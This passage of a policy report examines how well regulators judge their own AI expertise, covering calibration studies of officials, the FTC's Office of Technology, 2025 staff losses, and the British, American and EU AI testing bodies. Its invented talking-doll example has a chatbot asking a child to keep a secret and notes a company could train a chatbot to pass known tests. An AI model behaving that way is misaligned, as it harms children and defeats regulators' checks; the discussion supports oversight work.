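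People who dealt with regulators more closely drew finer distinctions between them. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, calling some regulators world-leading on AI. She thought others lacked the capacity or had "not even thought about AI". She counted Ofcom among the advanced ones, along with the financial, competition and data protection regulators. Ofcom's high opinion of its own expertise therefore has some outside support, though techUK represents companies that these bodies regulate, and it favoured leaving AI to these regulators.

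At the same hearing, Florian Ostmann of the Turing Institute said that large language models could strain the technology-neutral approach of many existing rules, which specify outcomes for consumers and leave companies to choose the technology. The fraud ban that the US Federal Election Commission applied to AI-generated ads is one such rule. Ostmann thought regulators may not understand how the models work or see enough of how companies develop them. If he is right, an agency that feels competent because its rules never mention AI may be underestimating what it needs to know. A financial regulator can forbid misleading advice without mentioning chatbots, but it has to know how to test a chatbot to prove that it systematically misleads customers.

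The Turing Institute has since produced *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* (2026). The framework describes the capabilities that regulating AI requires at each stage of a regulator's work, so two regulators that use it are at least comparing themselves with the same list. The tool has three optional levels:

| Level | What the regulator rates |
| --- | --- |
| Summary assessment | The capability of the whole organisation, in outline |
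| Regulatory stage assessment | One stage of its work, such as enforcement |
| Regulatory activity assessment | A single activity within a stage, such as examining a company's test results |

The Institute expects people in different roles to use different levels. A chief executive might complete the summary while an enforcement manager works through the activities. Comparing their answers could reveal a mistaken rating. If the chief executive rates the agency as ready but the people who would have to examine a chatbot rate themselves as unprepared, at least one of them is wrong. But a team that wrongly believes it can audit a model will still rate itself highly.

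### Evidence from other countries

Evidence from outside Britain is mostly consistent with the British evidence, but little of it measures the same thing. The December 2025 survey of financial supervisors, for example, covers only one kind of regulator. *Pathways on Capacity Building*, which grew out of a May 2025 meeting of AI supervisors, policymakers and researchers at UNESCO, describes "a remarkable convergence" around challenges such as building institutional capacity. But people who attend a meeting about capacity building presumably think that capacity is a problem.

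In early 2026 the American nonprofit Fathom commissioned more than 50 interviews with policy leaders, regulators, civil society and industry in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) concluded that readiness follows a consistent pattern across these places. Fathom was studying readiness for independent verification, in which outside organisations evaluate AI systems, and it campaigns for that approach. A country could be ready for outside evaluators because its regulators doubt that they could do the job themselves, so readiness would not imply that regulators are confident in their own expertise.

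Several other tools are too general or cover a different subject. The Australian Department of Finance's *Regulator Maturity Model and Self-Assessment tool* lets federal regulators rate themselves as a whole or by function. It also tracks how their capability changes over time, which would be very useful for AI, but it covers regulation in general. The Department for Business and Trade's *Core regulatory skills framework* (2026), a voluntary British scheme, is also about regulation in general. *Preparing for AI* is about how regulators can use AI themselves.

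### How well officials judge what they know

The largest test of officials' calibration comes from national security. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four defence and intelligence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and over 90% of most cohorts took part. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. The survey produced more than 60,000 estimates, which let Friedman check whether statements that officials thought 90% likely were true 90% of the time.

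| What officials estimated | How often the statements were true |
| --- | --- |
| 10% chance | 32% |
| 90% chance | 57% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Even when officials said they were completely sure, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, as were civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. Friedman also recruited 775 people online to take one of the surveys. They were about as overconfident as the officials, so a career in national security does not seem to have made the officials less overconfident.

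He gave each official a Brier score, which squares the gap between each estimate and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Someone who estimates 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

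The statements the officials thought more likely did turn out to be true more often, but the officials overstated how much they knew, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer. Leaders who receive advice from such officials should still use it but discount its certainty. In the earlier worked example, the leaders made the same kind of mistake when they were 80% confident in staff who were right 60% of the time.

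A short training exercise improved officials' scores. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took them about two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but it closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and the score they would have got by answering 50% throughout. The trained officials took the survey straight after the reading, and Friedman wants repeated surveys to find out whether such gains last.

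Officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%. An agency may therefore get a gloomier picture if it asks its staff how likely an AI system is to be dangerous than if it asks how likely the system is to be safe. In the same way, asking how likely a rule is to do damage could make that damage seem more likely.

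Survey answers are quick guesses, and Friedman presents them only as evidence about intuition. Official judgements usually pass through colleagues and managers, which may change or even reverse the bias. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit were underconfident. Of two smaller studies of American intelligence judgements, one found overconfidence that shrank over time and the other found a mixture of both errors. If regulators resemble the Canadian unit, their published documents could be more hesitant than the evidence warrants, even though the individuals who wrote them were overconfident.

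Friedman's officials rated the truth of particular statements. *Bureaucratic expertise, overconfidence, and policy choice* (Liu, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz, 2017) examined how 579 officials at agencies whose work bears on climate change rated their own expertise. Officials with more relevant experience rated their expertise higher, but they also overrated it more. The more overconfident officials tended to make riskier policy choices, regardless of their demographic background, attitudes and political ideology.

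This research comes closer than the rest to linking self-confidence with regulatory choices, and it suggests that overconfident officials are bolder. It cannot show that overconfidence caused the boldness, because officials who like bold policies may persuade themselves that they know enough to justify them. Overconfidence is also hard to measure among specialists, since researchers need an independent benchmark of what each official knows. A general test of climate science, for example, could make a flood engineer look overconfident when she has rated her knowledge of floods correctly.

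The result is also hard to apply to AI because an agency can err by acting or by not acting, so it is unclear which choice counts as risky.

Experiments are better than surveys at showing cause and effect. Pereira and Öhberg ran two with Swedish politicians, about three-quarters of them local councillors and mayors (*The Expertise Paradox*, 2023). In the first, 1,669 politicians picked the policy areas they knew best and least from a list of five, such as healthcare and housing. Each was then randomly assigned to read a fictional appeal from voters about one of those two areas. The voters always disagreed with the politician.

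Politicians were more dismissive of voters in the area they knew best. On a seven-point scale, they agreed less that the voters understood the complexity of the issue (by 0.28 points, from an average of 2.8) and that the voters had based their opinion on facts (by 0.35). They may have been right, since people who know a subject well can often see that others don't. They also agreed less that the voters spoke for the majority (by 0.17), although this effect faded in one of Pereira and Öhberg's checks. Their expertise did little to justify that judgment, since on four of the five issues the politicians who knew least had views closer to the electorate's.

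The effect came mainly from politicians with college degrees, and years in office made no clear difference. Among the climate officials, by contrast, those with more experience were more overconfident. The two results may not conflict, because time in office is a poor measure of experience with a subject.

The second experiment, with 1,143 politicians, tested whether feeling like an expert made them surer of themselves. One group spent two minutes describing an occasion when their policy expertise had helped solve a problem, and another described how they first became interested in politics. Those who had recalled their expertise agreed less with the statement "I often have doubts about my own decisions in office", by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. If the exercise had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.08), and researchers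 usually want fewer than 5. The exercise also had no detectable effect on how willing the politicians were to call some ideas a waste of time.

These findings are fairly weak support for the researchers' theory, though they call the results reassuring. Pereira and Öhberg did not register either experiment in advance, so they had more freedom to choose among analyses afterwards. The experiment could also easily understate how much real expertise affects confidence, because two minutes of reminiscing is a very mild treatment compared with years of being the person colleagues consult.

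### Whether the findings apply to AI regulators

The officials in these studies mostly overestimated their own judgement, while many AI regulators say they know too little. One explanation is that AI is new to them. Pereira and Öhberg cite psychological research in which people judged their own knowledge more accurately in unfamiliar fields than in familiar ones, such as their college major. On that basis, a regulator new to AI may be roughly right to doubt itself, but the risk of overconfidence would grow as its staff gained experience, because its confidence could rise faster than its expertise.

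A regulator could also mistake AI for something familiar. HSE's approach is sensible for much workplace AI, because a guard that keeps people away from a robot arm works the same way whatever software moves the arm. But the approach could mislead HSE if an AI system behaves in ways that older machines never did. A regulator would describe AI as one more new technology whether it had correctly recognised a familiar problem or missed a new one.

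Regulators can also doubt their agency's ability while being too certain about facts. A commissioner might say in the same meeting that her agency lacks the expertise to write a rule on deepfakes and that deepfakes have a 5% chance of affecting the next election. Friedman's results suggest that she should be much less sure of the 5%. His training would probably make her more cautious about that estimate, but it would not help her judge whether her agency could write the rule. It might make her somewhat more open to regulating, because a 30% risk is harder to dismiss than a 5% one.

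Friedman's numbers also come from individual officials, whereas an agency's decision usually involves lawyers, economists, outside comments and several layers of managers. He cites research in which groups with diverse members corrected individual biases, and other research in which like-minded groups became more extreme. Whether his numbers apply to an agency therefore depends on how it makes decisions, which varies a great deal. A five-member commission split between two parties at least has members with a reason to challenge one another's certainty, though they may not listen to each other.

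### Reasons to exaggerate or hide a gap

Unlike the climate officials and Friedman's officers, who had little to gain from overrating or underrating themselves in a survey, regulators describing their capability to the government have a lot to gain, including funding. In 2023, according to Computer Weekly, the EHRC's chair, Baroness Falkner, said that the commission needed to boost its capability to oversee AI and could not do so without government funding. She may well have been right, since the commission says its budget has been falling for years, but the prospect of funding would have given her a reason to say so even if she were wrong.

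A regulator that wants to keep its remit has a reason to understate gaps in its expertise. Gilbert + Tobin report that the regulators in the 2022 study unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They had respectable grounds, because existing regulators know their own sectors and a chatbot that writes poems poses very different risks from one that recommends medical treatment. But they also stood to lose work to such a body, and admitting that they could not cope with AI would have strengthened the case for creating one.

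A regulator that wants both funding and remit is safest saying that it could do the job if the government paid for it. Admitting that its staff do not understand the technology and might not learn would be much more damaging. Complaints about funding are therefore weak evidence that regulators doubt their own technical ability, and admissions that embarrass the people making them deserve more weight. The 2022 interviewees' complaints that their leaders lacked technical knowledge are closer to such admissions, although it is easier to criticise one's bosses than oneself.

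Privacy probably also affects how regulators rate themselves. Regulators of every size described significant gaps in their expertise in the 2022 interviews, but Ofcom described hardly any in its public statement two years later. Ofcom may have been protecting its reputation, but two years of hiring and training could also explain the difference. Asking the same regulators privately and publicly in the same year would help separate the two explanations.

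A direct test of accuracy would take little time. Friedman writes that surveying officials, processing their answers and sending each of them feedback took roughly twenty minutes per cohort. An AI regulator could ask its staff to estimate the probability that a particular video is AI-generated, that a company's safety filter will withstand an afternoon of testing, or that a model's training exceeded a legal threshold, and then compare their estimates with the truth. Some questions should be forecasts, because Friedman's officials were even more overconfident about the future than about the present, and rules for a technology that changes this fast depend heavily on forecasts. If the staff did well and the agency still gave itself low marks on the Turing Institute's tool, it would be underconfident. Researchers would then have to follow the agency for several years to see whether it turned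 down rules it could have handled.

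## What in-house technical staff change

An agency that thinks it knows too little about AI can hire people who know more. To see what they would change, suppose the invented toy-safety agency now has the legal power to regulate the talking doll and the money to hire one engineer.

### From the first complaint to the courtroom

A mother complains to a regulator that her daughter's doll asked the girl to keep a secret. A complaints officer with no technical background would probably treat this as one faulty doll and offer a refund. An engineer on the agency's staff knows that every doll of this model gets its replies from the same chatbot, so the others could say the same thing. She searches for similar complaints and finds nine, which the office had filed under headings such as "sound quality". Without her, the agency would not have known that the ten complaints were connected.

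When the agency then writes to the company, a lawyer might ask whether the company has tested the doll for safety, and the company could truthfully answer yes. The engineer asks which version of the chatbot the company tested, whether it has changed since, how long the test conversations lasted and who came up with the child's lines. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that regulators who fall behind the technology cannot ask companies critical questions like these.

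The company answers that it ran 2,000 test conversations and found no harmful replies. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has never happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 0.15%. If 100,000 dolls each have 20 conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 harmful conversations every day. The test doesn't show that this is happening, but it can't rule it out. Without the engineer, the agency would probably have accepted the company's answer and closed the file.

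The next step is to write the rule. The lawyers' first draft says a doll "must not say anything harmful to a child", which no inspector can check. A testable rule has to specify how many conversations the inspectors will hold and how many failures they will allow. A doll that says something harmful in one conversation out of 100 would have about a 60% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 50 conversations (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), a standard that someone without training might think is strict. With 500 conversations, its chance of passing would be less than 1%. The engineer also advises keeping the test conversations secret, since the company could otherwise train the chatbot to pass them.

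Finally, the company sues, arguing that the number 500 is arbitrary. To survive hard look review, the agency needs a good reason for its choice, and the engineer's calculation is that reason. She also needs to have dealt with the company's objections earlier, when the agency invited comments on its draft. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) explains that an American agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing the rule in court, and that well-resourced companies can overwhelm an agency with technical material. Somebody therefore has to find the few comments that matter. Broughel thinks AI will make it much cheaper to produce such material. Even in 2017, before chatbots could write plausible comments, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on one decision by the US Federal Communications Commission were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general.

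An agency can hire outside experts to testify, but they are expensive. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has had the cost of expert witnesses on its list of management challenges since 2018, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). To save money, the FTC's competition lawyers used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. Many of these experts were probably economists rather than engineers, since the cases were about competition.

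The engineer is useful at each of these steps only if her colleagues involve her. The complaints office has to let her search its files, and the lawyers have to let her rewrite their questions.

### Absorptive capacity at the FDA and among vehicle regulators

Absorptive capacity, which the Turing Institute's researchers thought British regulators lacked, is an idea from research on how firms stay competitive when technology changes quickly. Ann Keller and colleagues applied it to regulators in *Regulatory Capacity* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2026). They compared how the FDA handled gene therapies, including the gene-editing tool CRISPR, with how several federal and state bodies handled connected and automated vehicles.

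Their data, released as *The capacity challenge* (2023), come from 33 interviews, 19 about gene editing and 14 about vehicles. The interviewees included regulators who review applications, company leaders, consultants, scientists and lawyers. The researchers found them through LinkedIn and the rosters of advisory committees and professional societies, then asked them to suggest others. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The 14 transcripts that the researchers could publish date from 2018 to 2020.

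Agencies that had the budget invested in knowledge much as firms do. Many that lacked money or had trouble recruiting found creative ways to get technical help. Some agencies preferred these arrangements because building up their own staff would have taken too long. Agencies also helped people outside understand and apply new knowledge, which Keller and colleagues call "convening" and "seeding". Regulators benefit when every company that applies to them understands the risks, whereas a firm has little reason to educate its competitors.

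The FDA was in a good position to learn. Keller and Taymor (2019), in *Public Sector Technical Capacity*, called it a likely "best-case" scenario because Congress has supported it more than most agencies. They found that it stayed visible among the scientists developing gene editing and that its earlier work on gene therapies had prepared it adequately for the new treatments. By 2020 its centre for biological products had received more than 900 applications to start human trials, according to AgencyIQ's *Top cell therapy regulators discuss communications flexibility at FOCR workshop*, and the FDA drew on this experience to write guidance for later applicants. A company knows its own product better than the FDA does, but the FDA also sees its competitors' applications.

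Vehicle regulators had a harder job because American law treats the driver separately from the vehicle and the road. When software drives the car, no agency is clearly responsible for examining the software.

| | Gene editing | Connected and automated vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who regulates | The FDA | Two federal agencies for vehicle safety and commercial vehicles, state motor vehicle departments for driver licensing, police for traffic law, and federal and state transport departments for roads |
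| Fit with existing rules | Good: companies use the FDA's existing process for new drugs | Poor: the rules assume a human driver |
| What interviewees expected | Mostly that the technology would reduce harm | Disagreement over whether it would make driving safer or more dangerous |

The last row comes from *Comparing regulatory processes in genome editing and autonomous vehicles* by Mukherjee, Posch and colleagues (2023), who used the same interviews. They argue that the regulatory institutions helped shape these expectations.

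Most AI regulators look more like the vehicle regulators than the FDA. One chatbot may give medical advice, write advertisements and talk to children, so it falls under several agencies. An engineer at one agency is little help to the others unless the agencies talk to each other. Each agency could truthfully say it lacks the expertise to regulate the chatbot, even if the government as a whole has enough.

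Keller and colleagues concluded from their interviews that regulators in many cases did not lag behind their private-sector counterparts in understanding the technology. If that is right, some agencies may be underconfident. But interviews are a weak way to measure expertise, and the companies that agreed to talk may have been those on good terms with their regulator. Gene therapy companies and investors were more critical in a later survey, *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States* (Modina, Ruggles and Makower, 2024), where they complained about FDA staff turnover and administrative inefficiency. Turnover can quickly reduce an agency's absorptive capacity if much of that capacity depends on the knowledge of the people who leave.

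### The FTC's Office of Technology

The FTC set up its Office of Technology in February 2023. It planned to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling its number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. The office wanted security and software engineers, data scientists and AI experts. The FTC had 1,217 full-time-equivalent staff that year, so technologists would have made up about 2% of the agency after the hiring.

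The office's job is to strengthen investigations, advise staff and commissioners on policy and research, and keep in touch with outside experts. These duties cover most of the steps in the doll example. Its staff worked on a January 2025 report about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Among other things, the report examined how hard it would be for a developer to switch cloud providers, which is difficult to judge without knowing how developers train their models. The office's influence on individual cases is harder to trace because lawyers sign the complaints.

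The FTC's Office of Technology survived the change of administration in 2025, but its current size is unclear. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated December, shows acting heads for it and several other offices. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, from April 2026, still lists it among the offices that support the agency's work, but the staffing tables have no separate line for it. When the FTC (2026) told a Senate committee which parts of the agency carry out its work, it named four and left out the Office of Technology. That may mean little, since it also left out the agency's legal office.

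The FTC's recent requests suggest that it now gives higher priority to other kinds of staff. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he needed more money partly to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals. But the agency has asked for technical resources when a new law required them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC described enforcing the law as unlike its other work and asked for $10 million, with $4 million for 19 staff and $6 million for computer systems. The request is an unusually precise estimate of the expertise the agency thought it lacked, though part of the money was for secure storage. Congress told the FTC to spend at least $10 million on the law but cut the agency's total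 budget by about 10%.

### The staff losses of 2025

The Trump administration's staff cuts in 2025 could show what happens when expertise leaves an agency. About 250 people left the FTC in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly twice the usual number, after the agency offered staff money to resign. Many of those who left had critical roles. The agency hired three lawyers from January through September. Axios (2025) reported that the FTC had lost far fewer staff than some other agencies, so the FTC is a fairly mild test.

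Official figures understate the FTC's loss of staff. The agency reports the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025, a drop of 5%. But these figures count work done over the whole year, so a full-time employee who left halfway through 2025 still counts as half a position.

Nobody seems to have measured how the departures affected the FTC's ability to handle technical cases. The agency returned nearly $334 million to consumers in 2024 and nearly $318 million in 2025, when it also reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon. These results are weak evidence of the effect, because such cases take years and the results partly reflect the work of people who have since left. If the loss of engineers matters, the first signs should be investigations the agency never opens or questions it never asks.

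The administration also changed the agency's leaders and priorities at around the same time, so a drop in AI cases after 2025 would not show that the loss of staff caused it. A better test would compare agencies that lost many technical staff with similar ones that lost few, based on what their investigators asked companies for before and after the losses. That comparison would still be unreliable if agencies cut engineers because they had already decided to do less about technology.

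The evidence from the FDA is also hard to interpret. In January 2026 an expert interviewed by Cell & Gene (2026) said that staffing had stayed relatively stable among the FDA officials who review gene therapy manufacturing, but that large losses at the agency's medical device centre could delay therapies that involve a device. The same month, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommended in *Opportunities to Modernize Medical Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) that the FDA fill workforce gaps and rebuild its internal policy capacity. But companies were complaining about turnover before the cuts, so some of these gaps probably predate them.

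An agency may be no less confident after it loses engineers. Its expertise falls as soon as they leave, but its leaders may not notice because the people who would have pointed out the gaps are gone. In the doll example, an agency without the engineer would have accepted the company's 2,000 conversations and felt quite sure of its decision.

### Pay, hiring and the revolving door

The FTC cannot legally pay its staff on the same scale as the Securities and Exchange Commission or the regulators of consumer finance and bank deposits. Its 2024 staff satisfaction score was above the government-wide average but one point below the average for medium-sized agencies, and it attributes that gap mainly to pay. The FTC therefore must compete for engineers with other regulators as well as AI companies, and hiring by one agency may weaken another.

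Hiring is slow, but the paperwork between a job's closing date and the offer is only part of the delay. That stage took the FTC an average of 48 days in 2024, down from 65 in 2022. But after the agency advertised for lawyers, paralegals and statisticians in September 2025, it had brought in one lawyer by late February and was still working on 32 other hires.

Agencies can instead borrow experts from industry through temporary placements called secondments. This is quicker, but the experts take much of their knowledge with them when they leave. Von Knebel warns that such arrangements can make a regulator more dependent on outsiders if it doesn't also build its own expertise.

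People who move between regulators and industry might also go easy on a future employer. Von Knebel cites evidence on both sides. Some studies found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives ambitious officials a reason to be competent and strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year in office. Both could be true, because companies may hire engineers for their skill and commissioners for their influence. Governments can require officials to wait before joining a company they regulated, but this makes the government job less attractive, particularly to engineers who could earn more elsewhere.

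### When expertise makes an agency more cautious

Engineers can also lower an agency's confidence by showing it how little it knows. Before the toy-safety agency hired its engineer, its director might have thought that a test of 50 conversations would catch nearly every bad doll. The engineer shows her that it would miss 60% of the dolls that fail once in 100 conversations. She might then decide the rule is not worth having, or pay for a longer test. Here the longer test is cheap, so her doubts should lead to a better rule.

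With the most advanced AI models, the engineer may have to report that nobody has a reliable test. The director could easily take this as a sign that her agency is not competent enough to regulate, although no other agency could do better. A good engineer would tell her which unknowns the agency could resolve by spending more.

There is no direct evidence on how often technical staff make regulators more cautious. In the study of climate officials described earlier, those with more relevant experience overrated their expertise more, which suggests the opposite effect. But the study compared officials with one another and did not cover what happens when an agency hires its first specialists.

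### The case for a new agency

Congress does not always respond to a lack of expertise by paying for more of it. A 1991 banking law gave the FTC duties concerning institutions that take deposits without federal insurance. According to the FTC's budget documents, the agency did not have the resources or expertise to perform those duties effectively. Since 1992 Congress has barred the agency from spending money on some or all of them.

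In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (December 2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart call on Congress to create a new expert agency. Regulatory debt is their term for the problems that build up when a government keeps applying old laws to new technologies they do not fit. Their example is from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The new agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They think one agency should do all of this because AI companies depend on data, cloud computing and app stores, which the US has never properly regulated.

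A rival proposal, suggested by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis in the summer of 2026, is an industry-run body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay industry salaries and hire quickly, which would solve two of the FTC's problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law and the SEC supervises it. An AI version would still need a government agency with enough expertise to check its work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator of any kind was a flawed idea.

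Broughel's essay suggests a more basic objection, although it is about agencies that adopt AI tools rather than a new regulator. He thinks officials' incentives hold agencies back more than a lack of information does. If so, a more capable agency may just produce better-looking justifications for what it already wanted to do. This fits the US Federal Election Commission's rejection of rules on AI in campaign ads, for which the chairman gave three other reasons that he considered sufficient on their own. The doll example fits less well, because that agency wanted to protect children but failed to see that it had a problem. Engineers are most useful to an agency that is willing to act but does not know what to look for.

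A new agency would also begin without the experience that helped the FDA, which had reviewed gene therapies for years before gene editing arrived. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the existing regulators. Congress could give it a head start by transferring existing teams, such as the FTC's Office of Technology, but the FTC would then have to police AI companies' advertising and privacy promises without that office.

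## AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office

A government can put many of its AI specialists in one central body instead of spreading them across its regulators. Britain and the United States have done this with bodies that test advanced models but cannot make rules. The European Union wrote binding rules for such models, and the AI Office that enforces them is still building the expertise to do so.

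### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article also reports that the British government freed the institute from much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025, although the office was about to gain legal powers and the institute had none. Two moves are weak evidence, but they suggest that a lack of legal powers does not put specialists off.

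The institute's expertise doesn't give it the power to block a model's release. Suppose it tests a new model and finds that the model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computer network. The institute needed the developer's permission to run the test, so a developer that feared a bad result could have refused. The institute tells the developer, which can retrain the model, add a filter, postpone the release or do nothing. It can also tell ministers, who can call the developer's chief executive, warn hospitals or ask Parliament for a new law. Ofcom can act against some online services, and the police can arrest the amateur after a break-in, but neither ministers nor any British regulator has a general power to order the developer to withhold the model.

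The arrangement probably works better than it sounds. Most developers don't want to sell a tool for attacking hospitals, and a private warning from people who understand the model may get it fixed within days, much faster than a regulator could write a rule. It fails when the institute thinks a risk is unacceptable and the developer disagrees, which is the case that worried the Commons business committee. The clause that ministers proposed in October would let the government test models without permission, but a developer who disagreed with the result could still release the model unless somebody had the power to act on that result.

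So far the institute's expertise has not led to binding rules on advanced models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won, and took over a well-funded institute that could advise on the details. More than two years later, the Commons committee was still making the case for an AI law. Ministers are unlikely to have delayed because they thought nobody in government understood the models.

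Economic policy is a more likely reason. The government has been asking regulators to show how they support growth, and a law aimed at a few mostly American companies could also cause a dispute with Washington.

The institute's own position may have contributed too. Because it tests models by invitation, it has a reason not to campaign for compulsory testing. Its specialists may also have made ministers more cautious by explaining how unreliable the tests for advanced models still are. Both explanations are guesses. Even without reliable tests, a minister who wanted a law could have required companies to report incidents.

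### The American centre

The British institute's American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

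CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill to put the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, which is a rough outside estimate of its expertise gap. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, has also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

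Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, has been acting director since (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The centre still has access to the leading companies' models. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). These agreements are voluntary, as in Britain.

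In Washington, though, the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has legal powers over AI companies, including the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. The hospital finding could in principle reach officials with the power to act on it without leaving the department. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers American hospitals.

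A result would go no further mainly because the administration does not want to regulate. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the centre as a place to ask whether a model is safe, then added, "And we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Neither man said that the government understood AI too poorly to regulate it. Giving the centre Obernolte's $100 million would produce better tests but presumably wouldn't change Lutnick's position.

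The tasks of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its experts may therefore have to argue against a British or European rule that their test results would support.

Published results could help Congress or a state legislature write a law even if the administration didn't want one. But the centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST's website does have the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. A poor result for a Chinese model wouldn't embarrass officials in Washington, and the centre's remit includes evaluating "adversary" systems.

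Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October, the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, in which case a finding about hospitals would reach powerful people sooner but might never reach the public.

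ABC News compares AI testing with car safety. The US vehicle safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, so a bad result reaches colleagues who can change the rules. The EU has tried to build roughly the same arrangement for AI.

### The EU's powers and its staff

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, about six months before the AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD. The EU therefore had a few specialists before the law took effect. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)).

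Two years later the total was still "more than 140", according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She was answering a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Over 40 of the staff worked in the safety unit, she said, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 in late July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office planned to add 38 people. Even if they all joined the safety unit, it would have fewer than half the 160 supervisory staff that Pour Demain, a nonprofit, recommends by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU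 AI Office Actually Have?*).

The office also relies on outside experts. It issued a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, as does Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. But the panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Contractors can run tests, but the office's own staff have to decide which tests to order and whether to trust the results.

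Article 70 of the AI Act also requires each national authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI technology in depth, as well as cybersecurity, fundamental rights and other subjects. Every two years, each member state must report to the Commission on its authorities' funding and staff, and assess whether they are adequate. This comes close to an official survey of the perceived expertise gap. States may overstate their authorities' adequacy, however, because a state that reports inadequate resources is admitting that it has broken the law.

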